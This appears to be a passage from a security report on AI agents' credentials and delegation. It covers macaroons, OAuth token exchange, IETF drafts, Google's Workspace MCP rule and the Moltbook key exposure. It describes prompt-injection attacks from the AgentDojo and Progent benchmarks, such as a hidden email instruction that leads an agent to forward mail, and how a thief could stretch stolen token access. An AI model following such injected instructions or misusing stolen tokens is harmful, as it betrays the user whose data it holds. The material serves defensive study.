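Some designs also stop permissions from growing as work passes from one agent to another. CAPMAS uses macaroons, which are tokens that let any holder add restrictions but let nobody remove them. An agent with a token for the whole calendar can give a helper a version that covers only Thursday, and the helper can't turn it back into the original. However, this doesn't fix a first token that was too broad.

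Other systems check what the agent does with a token instead of restricting the token itself. Progent compares each proposed tool call, including details such as the recipient, with a written policy, and requires approval before the policy expands. ToolFence checks where sensitive values came from, so it can apply different rules to an address the user typed and one that appeared in an incoming message. This addresses the invoice problem more directly than any token scope does.

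These checks run in the agent's software or beside it. They can restrain an agent that has read a malicious email, but not a thief who has copied the underlying token and can use it without running them. Limits on the token itself apply to both the agent and the thief.

### Measuring the effect on attacks and on work

Narrow permissions could make an agent useless, so a fair test has to count both completed tasks and successful attacks. Edoardo Debenedetti, Jie Zhang and colleagues built such a test, *AgentDojo* (2024), which simulates office software, a messaging service, a travel-booking site and a bank. An agent attempts 97 ordinary tasks and another 629 tests that each pair a task with an instruction hidden in the data it reads.

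One of the defences tested is a simple form of task-based permission. The model lists the tools that the user's request requires before it sees any outside data, and the software withdraws the rest. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the hidden instruction succeeded in about 58% of tests without a defence and in about 7% with this one. Task completion rose from 69% to just over 72% without attacks, and from about 50% to 56% during attacks.

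In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the task were also sufficient for the attack. For example, an agent that must send email might receive a hidden instruction to send one to another address. Neither withdrawing tools nor narrowing a credential's scope can prevent this, because the attack uses the same access as the task. Withdrawing tools also works less well when the agent has to read something to learn what to do, such as when the user asks it to deal with whatever a certain email requests.

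Policies that check the details of each call can cover some of these cases. Tianneng Shi, Jingxuan He and colleagues tested Progent on the same benchmark and, in the first version of their paper (2025), reported that it cut the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2%. A revised version later that year reported 0%, again with little loss of completed work. The researchers wrote policies for environments they knew well, but a user with a dozen connected services would have to write them from scratch or trust a model to do it.

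Both studies used models that are now old, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often attacks on current agents would succeed. The comparison within each study is more useful because only the permissions changed. It suggests that removing unneeded access does little harm to an agent's performance on ordinary tasks, at least where someone can tell beforehand what those tasks are.

Zhou and Zhang add that evaluations should examine both what the agent did during the test and which unauthorized effects remain possible. An agent that never misuses its permission to delete mail will score perfectly on a test of its behaviour, but anyone who steals its token can still delete the user's mail. Neither experiment simulated the theft of a token.

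### Google's rule for agents in Workspace

Google will soon limit agents' access from the provider's side. On November 24, 2026, it released two tools for connecting agents to Workspace, its office services, and published new terms, the Workspace AI Tools Addendum. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Own Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents must use one of these tools to reach Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat or Tasks from February 1, 2027. Until now, many agents have used the same programming interfaces as ordinary applications, known as REST APIs.

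Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) describes two tools. Hosted MCP servers give cloud and web-based agents a fixed set of operations, such as searching mail or creating an event, and a command-line tool does a similar job for agents that run on the user's machine. The Next Web's *Google made Gmail and Drive easier for AI agents to use* describes an earlier version of the command-line tool as infrastructure for open-source agents such as OpenClaw.

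The addendum's central clause covers any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent" or that uses an AI model (Smith, 2026, *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*). The clause mentions only "a Google MCP", but Faisal and *Google Moves Workspace Agents to MCP on Feb 1* (gabrielanhaia, 2026) both treat the command-line tool as an accepted route. The addendum also forbids disguising an agent as something else, and Google can cut off a tool or suspend an account that breaks the rule. Backup jobs and other programs without AI can continue as before.

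#### What the Gmail server permits

The documented capabilities of Google's Gmail MCP server changed within three days of the announcement. On November 26, Smith found that the server could search and read mail, create drafts, apply labels and move messages to trash or spam. Only partners could use it to send, reply, forward or edit an existing draft, and Google had not said who could become a partner. On November 27, Kowalski (2026) reported in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* that the documentation now covered sending, replying, forwarding and four other mailbox tools.

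For a few days, the server's tools let an agent draft emails but not send them, a limit that Gmail's scopes don't provide. Users should not rely on limits of this kind. Agents that look up the available tools as they run benefit from improvements automatically, which Google presents as an advantage. An agent connected on Tuesday to write drafts might therefore have found a forwarding tool on Friday without its user changing anything, as long as its token already carried a scope that permits sending. An agent would need to forward email to carry out the injected instruction in the invoice example.

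#### The security case

Google says both tools include user confirmations, audit logs and administrator controls. It also says the MCP servers return summaries, whereas a program using the older interfaces would download raw data, so less of the mailbox may end up in the agent's transcripts. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) presents the tools together with a new gateway that lets companies apply the same security controls to many agents. When Google announced its usage tiers in May, it cited API abuse and unintended large-scale copying of data as reasons.

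Limiting an agent to a fixed set of operations is a form of least privilege. According to Smith's list, the Drive server can't share, move or delete files, so an injected instruction can't use it to share a folder with a stranger. Confirmations help most if Google's servers enforce them, because a tricked agent can't then turn them off.

Much of this protection disappears if someone steals the token. Smith explains that the older interfaces will keep working for agents after February 1, although this use will breach the terms and Google will limit it to the lowest usage tier. The terms are unlikely to deter a thief. A thief whose stolen token permits reading and sending could apparently call the older interface and bypass both the menu and the confirmations. The lower quota might slow the theft of many mailboxes, but Google expected fewer than 1% of active developers to need more than the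 standard tier, which suggests that the standard allowance is ample for copying a single mailbox.

The rule also relies on developers to declare honestly at the start, by ticking a box, whether their application is an agent. That should be enough to move well-known companies onto the new tools, but it is less effective against an application that was malicious from the beginning.

#### The objections

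Cost is one complaint. *Google Requires AI Agents to Use MCP for Gmail Data in 2027* (Touil, 2026) gives April 1, 2027, as the start of billing for the higher "Scaled" tier, and gabrielanhaia notes that paid MCP use will be billed from the first call. An illustration in *AI: Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents* (Parekh, 2026) gives prices of $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests. At those prices, an agent making 1,000 requests a day would cost $3 to $15 a month. A company running such agents for 10,000 people would pay $30,000 to $150,000 a month, which large firms could absorb more easily than small ones. A programmer with one agent would probably stay within the free quota.

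Limiting credentials also removes some useful functions. The Drive limits that block a malicious share also stop an agent from filing a finished report in the right folder. The addendum lets Google bar tools from keeping certain data derived from Workspace, including search indexes and user profiles, for more than 30 days. Smith points out that an assistant with a long-term index of the user's mail would have to rebuild it every month or give it up. The same limit would provide some security, because a thief who broke into the assistant maker's systems would find less data to steal.

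The objection about control is harder to answer on security grounds. Google sells its own assistant, Gemini, and now decides which operations competing agents may perform in Gmail. The public server could not send mail, but Anthropic's connector for Claude already advertised sending, replying and forwarding. Smith takes this as a sign of what partners get. TrustList's *Google Workspace will make AI agents use its MCP servers* reports that the addendum also bars developers from using Workspace data to build a rival service, which mainly protects Google rather than users, whom the confirmations and logs do protect.

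The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that the change could make agents harder to build. Parekh sees the rule as an opening bid in a negotiation over who gets paid, so the terms may change again before February.

The freelance programmer may be affected even without a commercial product. Smith reads the definitions as plausibly covering a personal script that passes an inbox to a language model, and Google has not addressed hobby use. If the programmer uses Gmail, moving the agent to the new tools is a good time to request narrower scopes. The programmer also needs to revoke the old grant, because its refresh token will otherwise keep working on the older interface.

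## Giving the agent credentials and an identity of its own

Limiting what a user's credential permits does not give the agent its own identity. If an agent signs in to a shop with its user's password, the shop cannot tell it from the user, so it cannot set a lower spending limit for the agent or list the agent's orders separately.

Such an agent is also hard to stop without disrupting its user's access. If it starts ordering the wrong things, the user has to change the password and end every session, which also signs out the user's phone and laptop. If the shop notices first and suspends the account, the user can't use it either. API keys have the same problem when several programs share one. Deleting the key that the freelance programmer's agent uses would also break any backup script that relies on it.

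When a service has no indication that its user is an agent, this can contribute to mistakes even without any misuse. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that enters a telemedicine portal with a physician's login. The portal treats the agent as able to use the whole patient record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only read text. It bases its diagnosis on the rest of the record and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had received information about the agent's limits, it could have asked a person to watch the video.

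*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, argues that unmodified OAuth forces developers either to let the agent replay the user's token or to give it a broad static key. This overstates the problem for the mailbox flow described earlier, where the user can revoke the application's grant separately. But the grant identifies a product, not a particular agent. If the programmer runs two copies of the same agent, the provider may not be able to tell them apart, and if one copy hands its token to a helper program, the provider won't see the helper at all.

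### Token exchange

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published a remedy in January 2020. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, or RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another at the authorization server, the part of a provider's system that issues tokens. For an agent, it works like this:

1. The user signs in and approves the agent's access, which produces a token representing the user.
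2. The agent obtains a credential of its own, such as a signed statement of its identity from the company that hosts it.
3. The agent sends both to the authorization server, the user's as the `subject_token` and its own as the `actor_token`. It also states which service it wants to call and what it wants to do there.
4. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this user.
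5. If so, the server issues a new token that names them both.

If the user is Sam, the contents of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.mail.example",
  "aud": "https://api.mail.example",
  "sub": "sam@freelance.example",
  "act": { "sub": "mail-agent-7f3a" },
  "scope": "mail.read mail.draft",
  "exp": 1796462100
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the server that issued the token, and `aud` identifies the service that should accept it. The `sub` ("subject") field identifies the user whose mailbox the agent is trying to access, and `act` ("actor") identifies the agent. The last line gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, which here is 09:15 UTC on December 5, 2026. The server signs the whole token, so an agent that changed any field would invalidate the token.

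The mail service can now record that mail-agent-7f3a read a message on Sam's behalf. It can also let Sam delete mail while refusing the same request from any agent. The authorization server can stop this agent by refusing its next token exchange, while Sam's password, phone and other agents keep working. Any token already issued to the agent expires within minutes.

Support for RFC 8693 does not guarantee any of this. The standard also allows what it calls impersonation, where the token has no `act` field and identifies only Sam. Even when the field is present, it doesn't prove who is sending the token, so someone who copies the token can pose as the agent until it expires, unless the service requires senders to prove they hold a private key tied to it.

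### Tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation

In token exchange, the provider's server vouches for the arrangement between user and agent. South and colleagues wanted the user to sign it. Their design extends OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, in which a provider issues an ID token stating who has signed in. It uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the same one that people already get when they sign in.
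- The Agent-ID token identifies the agent. It can be a bare identifier, or it can describe the agent's abilities and limitations, which is what the telemedicine portal lacked.
- The delegation token authorizes this agent to act for this user. It refers to the other two, for example by including a hash of each, and contains the limits, an expiry time and an address for checking whether the user has revoked it.

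The user first signs in and registers the agent with the provider, which an agent's maker could do in the background. The user then signs the delegation token. A service that receives it verifies the signature, confirms with the provider that the other two tokens are genuine, and checks the request against the limits. The token can also include an address to which services report what the agent did.

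A delegation signed with the user's own key gives a service better evidence of consent than a provider's record that someone once clicked "approve". But the user then has another key to protect, and anyone who steals it can create new agents that appear to have the user's consent. Most people have no such key today. If the agent's maker kept it for them, the signature would show only that the maker's system had approved the delegation.

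South and colleagues propose writing the agent's limits mainly as lists of resources, such as folders and web addresses, because ordinary software can enforce a list. They consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous to enforce directly. A user could still write "read the project folders but not the financial ones", which a language model would turn into rules for the user to check before signing. That check depends on the user noticing a missing folder, which gets harder as the list gets longer.

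They also suggest giving one assistant separate credentials for work and for private life. A service could then refuse to let the assistant use work documents to fill in a personal form.

Later in 2025, South edited the OpenID Foundation's white paper, which is more cautious about what existing standards can do. It concludes that OAuth works well for agents within one organisation's systems while the user is present. OAuth is weaker when an agent crosses between organisations, works for a long time unattended, or serves several people at once. For instance, if a couple share an agent that manages both their calendars, a token with one `sub` field can name only one of them. South found no popular protocol for shared agents.

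The white paper also describes a gap in MCP. An agent can prove its identity to an MCP server, but the server must then sign in to the mail or code service behind it, and developers were improvising that second step. The mail or code service may therefore receive no information about the agent. South warns that each vendor may invent its own form of agent identity, with its own weaknesses.

### Two IETF drafts of July 2026

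By July 2026, several dozen Internet-Drafts at the IETF dealt with some part of agent identity or delegation. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it.

#### Combining existing standards

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) introduce no new protocol in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. They work for six companies, including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the sign-in company Okta. Lombardo describes the draft's origins in *Assembly Required*, recalling an IETF meeting in Montreal where every group was approaching agents in its own way, although the tools for delegation already existed.

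One approach treats an agent as a workload, the industry term for a running program that needs to identify itself to other programs. Each agent gets exactly one identifier, which doesn't change during the life of its identity. When the agent starts, a provisioning system checks its software and environment, then issues a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The credential is short-lived, and the system renews it automatically.

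To reach a user's mailbox, the agent uses the authorization-code flow described earlier, but also authenticates with its own credential when it exchanges the code for an access token. The token identifies the user in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`, which normally identifies an application. For a single agent, these two fields give the mail service as much information as an `act` field would.

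Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because the keys last a long time, are hard to replace and do not show who is using them. They forbid giving any credential to the language model itself, so that an injected instruction can't make the model reveal one. A tool that receives an agent's token must not forward it to other services. Logs must record the agent, the user, the resource, the requested action and the decision, which is roughly what a shop would need to settle a disputed purchase.

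The framework suits companies better than individuals. Identifiers are unique within a trust domain, roughly the systems under one administrator, and a mail provider has no reason to trust a domain that consists of the programmer's laptop. Hosted agents are easier to identify because their maker can vouch for them. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) applies the framework to platforms that run many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement naming the individual agent, and the agent exchanges it for an access token. Carleton works at Anthropic, which suggests some commercial interest, but the document is a first draft, not a product description.

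Reactions at the IETF were mostly favourable. At a June meeting, Yaron Sheffer wanted the group to take up the work but thought it read like a "shopping list of standards" and left unclear how OAuth and workload identity fit together (IETF, 2026). IETF notes from July list several supporters, including Nick Steele of OpenAI, who co-wrote the draft. One participant objected that the draft conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload.

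By September 9, 2026, the IETF's workload identity group, WIMSE, had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft and replaced it with a successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text. The text is not an approved standard, and its details may still change.

#### A protocol for delegated credentials

*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) specifies the detailed delegation rules that the other draft leaves to OAuth. It also reuses existing standards, including token exchange and the structured permissions of Rich Authorization Requests, but adds a delegation server between the agent and the services it uses.

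The agent creates a new pair of cryptographic keys when it starts, preferably for every session, and derives its identifier from the public key. No administrator has to register it first. It proves that it holds the private key and asks the delegation server for a token, such as one that allows ten calls to read files in one Google Drive folder before a certain time. If the user's existing rules don't cover the request, the server asks the user.

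The delegation token names the user and the agent in the same `sub` and `act` fields as before. It also contains the permitted operations, a reference to the record of the user's consent, and an expiry time no more than an hour away, with 15 minutes recommended. It works only with the agent's private key. The user's OAuth tokens stay on the server, which makes the calls and returns the results, so the server is also a broker.

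An identifier made from a fresh key shows that two requests came from the same program, but not who wrote that program or whether it is trustworthy. The delegation server can restore some control by accepting only agents the user has approved in advance. An agent may also report which model it runs on, but Sweeney warns that the server can't verify this, so an operator could replace the model after the user consents.

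A compromised agent in this design has none of the user's OAuth tokens to steal, but it does have its own private key and delegation token. A thief who copied both could use them for up to an hour within the limits the user had set. Sweeney's claim that the design removes credential theft as an attack surface, because a compromised agent has nothing to steal, is therefore true only of the user's OAuth tokens.

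This draft has much less backing than the other. It is Sweeney's individual submission, still in its first version, and no working group has adopted it. It will expire on January 29, 2027, unless Sweeney renews it.

### When one agent delegates to another

A personal agent may divide a job among helpers, some of which call helpers of their own. Suppose Sam's mail agent asks a search helper to find last year's invoices. The simplest method is to give the helper the mail agent's token. According to the IETF, Karthik Rampalli said at the July meeting that every request then appears to come from the main agent, and the service can't identify which helper made it. Other participants replied that OAuth already has ways to prevent such sharing, including keys that never leave the program they belong to.

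Token exchange can record the chain by placing one `act` field inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "sam@freelance.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "search-helper-22",
    "act": { "sub": "mail-agent-7f3a" }
  }
}
```

An RFC 8693 token lists the helper making the request first and the agent that called it second. Names after the first are informational only, and services should base their decisions on the user and the helper. The standard doesn't require the helper's permissions to be narrower than those of the agent that called it.

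Even the record of a delegation can be false. In February 2026, a post to the IETF's OAuth mailing list reported a weakness called delegation chain splicing. Sweeney explains that a compromised program in the middle of a chain can submit a user's token from one job with an agent's token from another, and the server may then sign a token describing a delegation that never happened. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no widely used token format carried a delegation chain that a service could verify cryptographically.

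#### Narrowing with macaroons

Macaroons make narrowing automatic. Arnar Birgisson, Joe Gibbs Politz and colleagues introduced them in *Macaroons* (2014). The tokens use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a piece of text to produce a short tag. Nobody can feasibly compute the tag without the key or work out the key from the tag.

Suppose a calendar provider has a secret key *k* and issues a macaroon to Sam's main agent. The agent wants a helper to see only Thursday, and the helper wants a second helper to have access only until 17:00. The tags are:

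```text
s0 = HMAC(k,  "calendar token 81")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "Thursday only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "until 17:00")
```

The provider gives the main agent the token's name and *s0*. The agent uses *s0* as the key for a new tag, *s1*. It gives the helper the name, the restriction and *s1*, but keeps *s0* to itself. The helper does the same with *s1* to produce *s2* for the second helper.

When the second helper asks for Thursday's events, it sends the name, both restrictions and *s2*. The provider starts from *k*, recomputes all three tags and compares the last one with *s2*. If they match, it checks that the request is for Thursday and that it isn't yet 17:00. The second helper can't drop the Thursday restriction, because it would need *s0* to calculate a matching tag. It could add a third restriction, but that would only reduce what the token allows, because every restriction must hold.

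None of this requires contacting the provider until someone uses the token. The protection depends on the main agent keeping *s0* to itself, and a careless or tricked agent could hand over the original. The provider must also understand each restriction to enforce it, so it still can't limit the token to a particular purpose.

Sweeney's protocol also narrows permissions at each step, but the delegation server does the checking. An agent must request a token for its helper from the server, which issues one only if the new permissions are a strict subset of the old ones. The server then signs a receipt that links the two tokens and names both agents, which is meant to prevent splicing. Sweeney recommends a maximum of five links in a chain. The drawback is that every handover requires the server, so an outage stops all delegation and the server's operator sees every step.

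#### Revoking one link

The server's involvement makes revocation easier. If Sam cancels the first helper's token, Sweeney requires the server to disable it within one second and every token derived from it within five seconds, so the second helper stops too while the main agent continues. These times are requirements in a draft rather than measurements from a running service.

A basic macaroon has no such way to revoke a single link. The provider can reject "calendar token 81", but that disables the main agent and both helpers together. To keep one link revocable, the main agent can add a restriction requiring the helper to present fresh confirmation from another service. If that service stops confirming, the helper loses access but the main agent keeps it. A short expiry time is simpler and often enough for a job that takes minutes.

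An agent can keep its access after one of the delegations to it is cancelled. In VERA, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, delegations form a network, and a helper keeps its access as long as at least one independent valid path leads to it. If Sam's mail agent and travel agent both use the same booking helper, Sam can cancel the mail agent's delegation to it without interrupting a trip. This is convenient when the mail agent's job has ended, but dangerous if a thief controls the helper. In that case, Sam needs to revoke every path or block the helper's own identity.

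### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in early 2026 and gave each agent its own API key. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz describes finding a database that exposed about 1.5 million of these keys. Anyone who copied a key could post and send messages as its agent.

The researchers found the flaw by browsing Moltbook, whose pages contained a key for Supabase, the service that hosted its database. Supabase designs this kind of key to be public, but relies on the customer to set rules for which rows each visitor may see. Moltbook had set none, so anyone could use the key to read and write to the whole database. Moltbook's founder had said that AI wrote all the site's code.

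Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on January 31. The first fix, at 23:29, protected the table of agent keys, but an hour later the researchers found they could still edit other people's posts, and they edited one as a test. Moltbook closed the last known gap at 01:00, just over three hours after the first message. Wiz shows what an attacker could have done but doesn't report that anyone took over an agent. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same flaw independently, so it was not hard to discover.

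Separate keys did limit what a thief could reach. A Moltbook key worked only on Moltbook, so it couldn't open the owner's mailbox, as a shared password might have. Some owners lost this protection because their agents had sent OpenAI keys in private messages, which the same database stored unencrypted.

The separate keys did not contain the breach within Moltbook, because the site stored them all together in readable form. It could have stored only a hash of each key, which is enough to check a key that an agent presents but can't be used to impersonate the agent. Or each agent could have kept a private key and given Moltbook only the matching public key, as in the two IETF drafts. Either method would have made the copied table far less useful to an attacker, but outsiders could also write to the database, so an attacker could still have replaced an agent's public key or edited its posts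 without any key.

Moltbook also shows that an agent's name can be poor evidence of who or what is behind it. The 1.5 million agents belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, because the site didn't limit how many a person could register. It also couldn't check whether an agent was an AI, so a person could post as one with a short script. A service that wants to hold someone responsible needs the link to a user at least as much as the agent's own name.

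### Waiting for services to adopt the scheme

A user can't make a service use the `act` field. South and colleagues' design needs providers to accept new tokens, and Kasselman and colleagues' needs them to recognise the system that vouches for each agent. Sweeney avoids part of this problem by letting the delegation server use ordinary credentials at services that haven't changed, but only the delegation server, not those services, can identify which agent is acting.

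People who need something now can give the agent accounts of its own and share things with them, as they would with a human assistant. For the freelance programmer, the result might look like this:

| Access | Identity the agent can use now | How the programmer cuts off the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | The separate mailbox that receives clients' mail | Stop forwarding and close the mailbox |
| Code | A separate account, invited to one repository | Remove that account from the repository |
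| Calendar | A separate account that sees free and busy times | Stop sharing the calendar |
| Chat | The bot's existing account | Replace the bot's token |
| AI models | A key used only by this agent | Delete the key |

In each case, the programmer keeps their own access. The logs will record the agent's account, but not that it was acting for the programmer. Some services charge for extra accounts or forbid them, and banks and shops often offer nothing comparable. The programmer should also send password resets for the agent's accounts to an address the agent can't read, so that a thief who gets into the agent's mailbox can't use them.

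### Whether agent identities allow tracking

If an agent shows every shop, airline and clinic the same identifier, those companies can combine their records and track the user across them. The identity provider may learn even more, because services contact it to check tokens.

South and colleagues propose verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a person or an agent can hold and present directly. These can support selective disclosure, so an agent might prove that an adult has authorized it to spend up to $200 without giving the user's name or date of birth. South and colleagues concede that sign-in providers already have well-tested methods for renewing and revoking tokens, which developers would have to rebuild for verifiable credentials. They expect combining the two systems to be more practical.

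Kasselman and colleagues recommend putting as little personal information as possible in tokens and restricting each token to one service. They also suggest opaque tokens, which are random strings that a service can interpret only by asking the server that issued them. This hides details from anyone who finds the token in a log, but it lets the issuer see more about when and where the agent works. Their requirements for a stable identifier and lasting audit records also conflict with privacy, because the history that helps a user trace a theft can reveal what the user does all day.

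How much privacy a user loses depends on the service. A shop already knows which customer has signed in, so identifying the agent reveals only that the customer used an agent and which one. A public website that people normally read without signing in would learn far more if it required every agent to identify its user. In both cases, using a different identifier at each service would keep services from easily matching their records. Sweeney's use of a new key for every session goes further, though the delegation server still sees all of the user's activity.

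### Identification as a way to exclude rivals

A service that can recognise agents can also refuse them, and it may have commercial reasons to do so. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is a test case. It concerns Comet, a web browser whose built-in assistant could sign in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things there at the customer's request.

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for instance through the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser software. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the same terms allow agents only on the public parts of the site. An agent that identified itself as required therefore couldn't shop. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity refused to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block its Comet assistant. Amazon said that it couldn't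 distinguish Comet's activity from a person's.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* lists Amazon's complaints that Perplexity's Comet made shopping worse, created privacy weaknesses and generated traffic that Amazon had to filter out before charging advertisers. On March 9, 2026, a district court temporarily barred Comet from customers' accounts. It held that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even if customers had given theirs.

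The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on August 4. It concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win on these laws because the customer, with the assistant's help, is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The institute and EFF, a digital rights group, had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the laws. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider and called Comet "uniquely reckless".

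That attempt failed on September 10. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion, in which Judge Milan Smith wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology." The lawsuit continued in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September 21, Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse from its store and returned to the lower court, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted.

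The August ruling dealt with a temporary ban and two anti-hacking laws. It doesn't establish that agents may stay anonymous or that Amazon has to serve them. The block on Muse also shows that a platform can act without a court order.

Still, as long as identified agents get less access than hidden ones, their makers have a reason to hide them, and users lose the separate logs and easy revocation described above. Selective disclosure could reduce the problem by letting an agent prove that a customer has authorized it to spend a certain amount, without revealing which company made it. A shop could then apply limits to agents in general but would find it harder to favour its own. No token format can stop a shop from refusing every outside agent. Makers would have more reason to identify their agents if doing so allowed the agents to complete a purchase.

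### Agents that use the user's browser session

Comet also illustrates a technical objection. An agent that clicks through a website in the user's signed-in browser never requests an OAuth token, so the site receives the user's session cookie and nothing that identifies the agent. South warns in the white paper that such agents bypass the controls built for APIs. Users have good reason to choose them because they work on sites that offer no API.

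One response is for the agent to sign its web requests with its own key, which would let a site recognise the agent even when it uses a person's session. The session cookie would still permit everything the user can do, so the site would have to decide what to withhold from the agent. Another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on request signing. According to IETF notes from July, Sheffer said WIMSE's own method for signing requests was not aligned with that group's, which suggests that the work needs coordination.

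A website can instead give agents their own access. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026) describes a website, built for the research, on which a user grants an agent its own delegated access. An authorization service then issues session keys whose lifetimes depend on how far the user trusts the agent. Each key has two time limits, the shorter of which is two hours for a highly trusted agent and five minutes for one with low trust. This shows that a website can offer delegation without handing over the user's session, but the researchers controlled both the site and the agent's scripts. A large shop would have to change its sign-in system and would need a reason to do so.

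Neither method exposes an agent posing as a human. A thief with a stolen cookie won't sign requests with an agent's key, so a site can't treat a missing signature as proof that a person is present. Agent identities mainly help with agents whose makers cooperate, by making their actions traceable and their access easy to cut off. If a site offers only the user's own session, the nearest substitute for an agent identity is a separate account with a small balance or a low spending limit.

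## Making stolen tokens expire or fail

An agent with its own identity still sends tokens that may work for anyone who copies them. Providers can make a copied token less useful by shortening token lifetimes, replacing refresh tokens after each use, restricting access tokens to one service, or requiring the sender to prove it holds a private key. Users control few of these settings, but they can choose services and agents that support them.

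These defences were designed for OAuth tokens, so they normally don't protect an API key pasted into a configuration file. According to a figure cited in *AI Identity*, 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys.

### Short lifetimes

If an agent renews its one-hour access token only when the old one expires, a thief who copies the current token at a random moment can use it for up to an hour, and for 30 minutes on average. The average is half the token's lifetime, so it would be five minutes for a ten-minute token.

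A refresh token without an expiry date works until someone revokes it. If a thief copied it from the same file as the access token, shortening the access token's lifetime would hardly help, because the thief could keep requesting new access tokens.

Short lifetimes help most when a thief finds a token long after it leaked. Half of the credentials that Truffle Security found still working had been public for over two years. A one-hour token would have expired within an hour of leaking. Even if a thief waited only 30 minutes before trying a one-hour access token, it would have expired about half the time.

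A prepared thief can still do a lot in half an hour. Wiz recorded a 30-hour burst of requests on a stolen model key, and at that pace a thief could make more than 13,000 requests in half an hour. If a mail service allowed that rate and returned one message per request, the thief could copy most of a 20,000-message mailbox. The thief could also use the mailbox to reset the password on another account, which takes a minute or two, and would keep access to that account after the mailbox token expired.

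Token lifetimes can't shrink indefinitely. An agent with five-minute tokens has to renew them 288 times a day, compared with 24 for one-hour tokens, and it stops working soon after the provider's token server goes down. Kasselman and colleagues describe short lifetimes as an alternative to systems for revoking credentials, but short lifetimes can replace revocation only if the credential used for renewal is well protected.

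RFC 9700, the IETF's security guidance for OAuth, recommends cancelling refresh tokens that have gone unused for some time. This removes grants that a user has forgotten, but it doesn't stop a thief who uses a stolen token regularly, because regular use keeps the token active.

Internet-Drafts differ on whether an agent should hold a refresh token. Sweeney cites one that would give agents delegated refresh tokens so they can work while the user is offline. Sweeney's own protocol keeps refresh tokens on the delegation server and gives agents only short-lived delegation tokens.

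### Replacing the refresh token after each use

With refresh-token rotation, the provider issues a new refresh token at every renewal and cancels the old one. It also remembers that both belong to the same grant, which lets it notice when someone uses an old token again. For an agent that renews every hour, a detected theft might go like this:

1. At 09:00, the agent receives an access token and refresh token A.
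2. At 09:20, a thief copies refresh token A but doesn't use it yet.
3. At 10:00, the agent presents A and receives a new access token and refresh token B. The provider cancels A.
4. At 10:30, the thief presents A. The provider sees that someone has already used it, so there must be two copies.
5. The provider can't tell which copy belongs to the agent, so it refuses the request and also cancels B.
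6. At 11:00, the agent tries to renew with B and fails. The user has to connect the account again.

The thief gets nothing from the refresh token in this case. Rotation also makes old backups less dangerous, since a refresh token in last night's backup no longer grants access once the agent has renewed it. But anyone who finds an old token can disconnect the agent by presenting it.

A thief gains more by using the stolen refresh token before the agent does. If the thief presents A at 09:20, the provider issues a new refresh token and an access token that lasts until 10:20. When the agent presents A at 10:00, the provider detects the reuse and cancels the thief's refresh token. But many services check access tokens without contacting the provider, so the thief's access token may keep working until 10:20. If the thief had renewed again at 09:59, the latest access token would last until 10:59.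 With one-hour tokens, a thief can get almost two hours of access this way.

These calculations assume that the agent keeps running. If the user closes the laptop at 18:00 on Friday and opens it at 09:00 on Monday, the thief can renew for 63 hours without causing a conflict. Rotation will not reveal the theft if the user never runs the agent again, or if the thief can read the agent's files continuously and copies only the access tokens.

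Rotation can also produce false alarms. If the connection fails after the provider issues B but before the agent receives it, the agent will try A again and look like a thief. Two copies of an agent sharing one credential file can cause the same problem. Some providers accept the previous token for a short period to allow for this, which also gives a thief a little more time. An unexpected request to reconnect an account is therefore a good reason to check recent activity before approving, though it doesn't prove theft.

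The IETF requires providers to use either rotation or proof of possession for refresh tokens issued to public clients, which are applications that can't keep their credentials secret, such as a program installed on a laptop. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires rotation for these clients. Oracle's access-management software can detect when a refresh token is reused and revoke all the refresh tokens it has issued.

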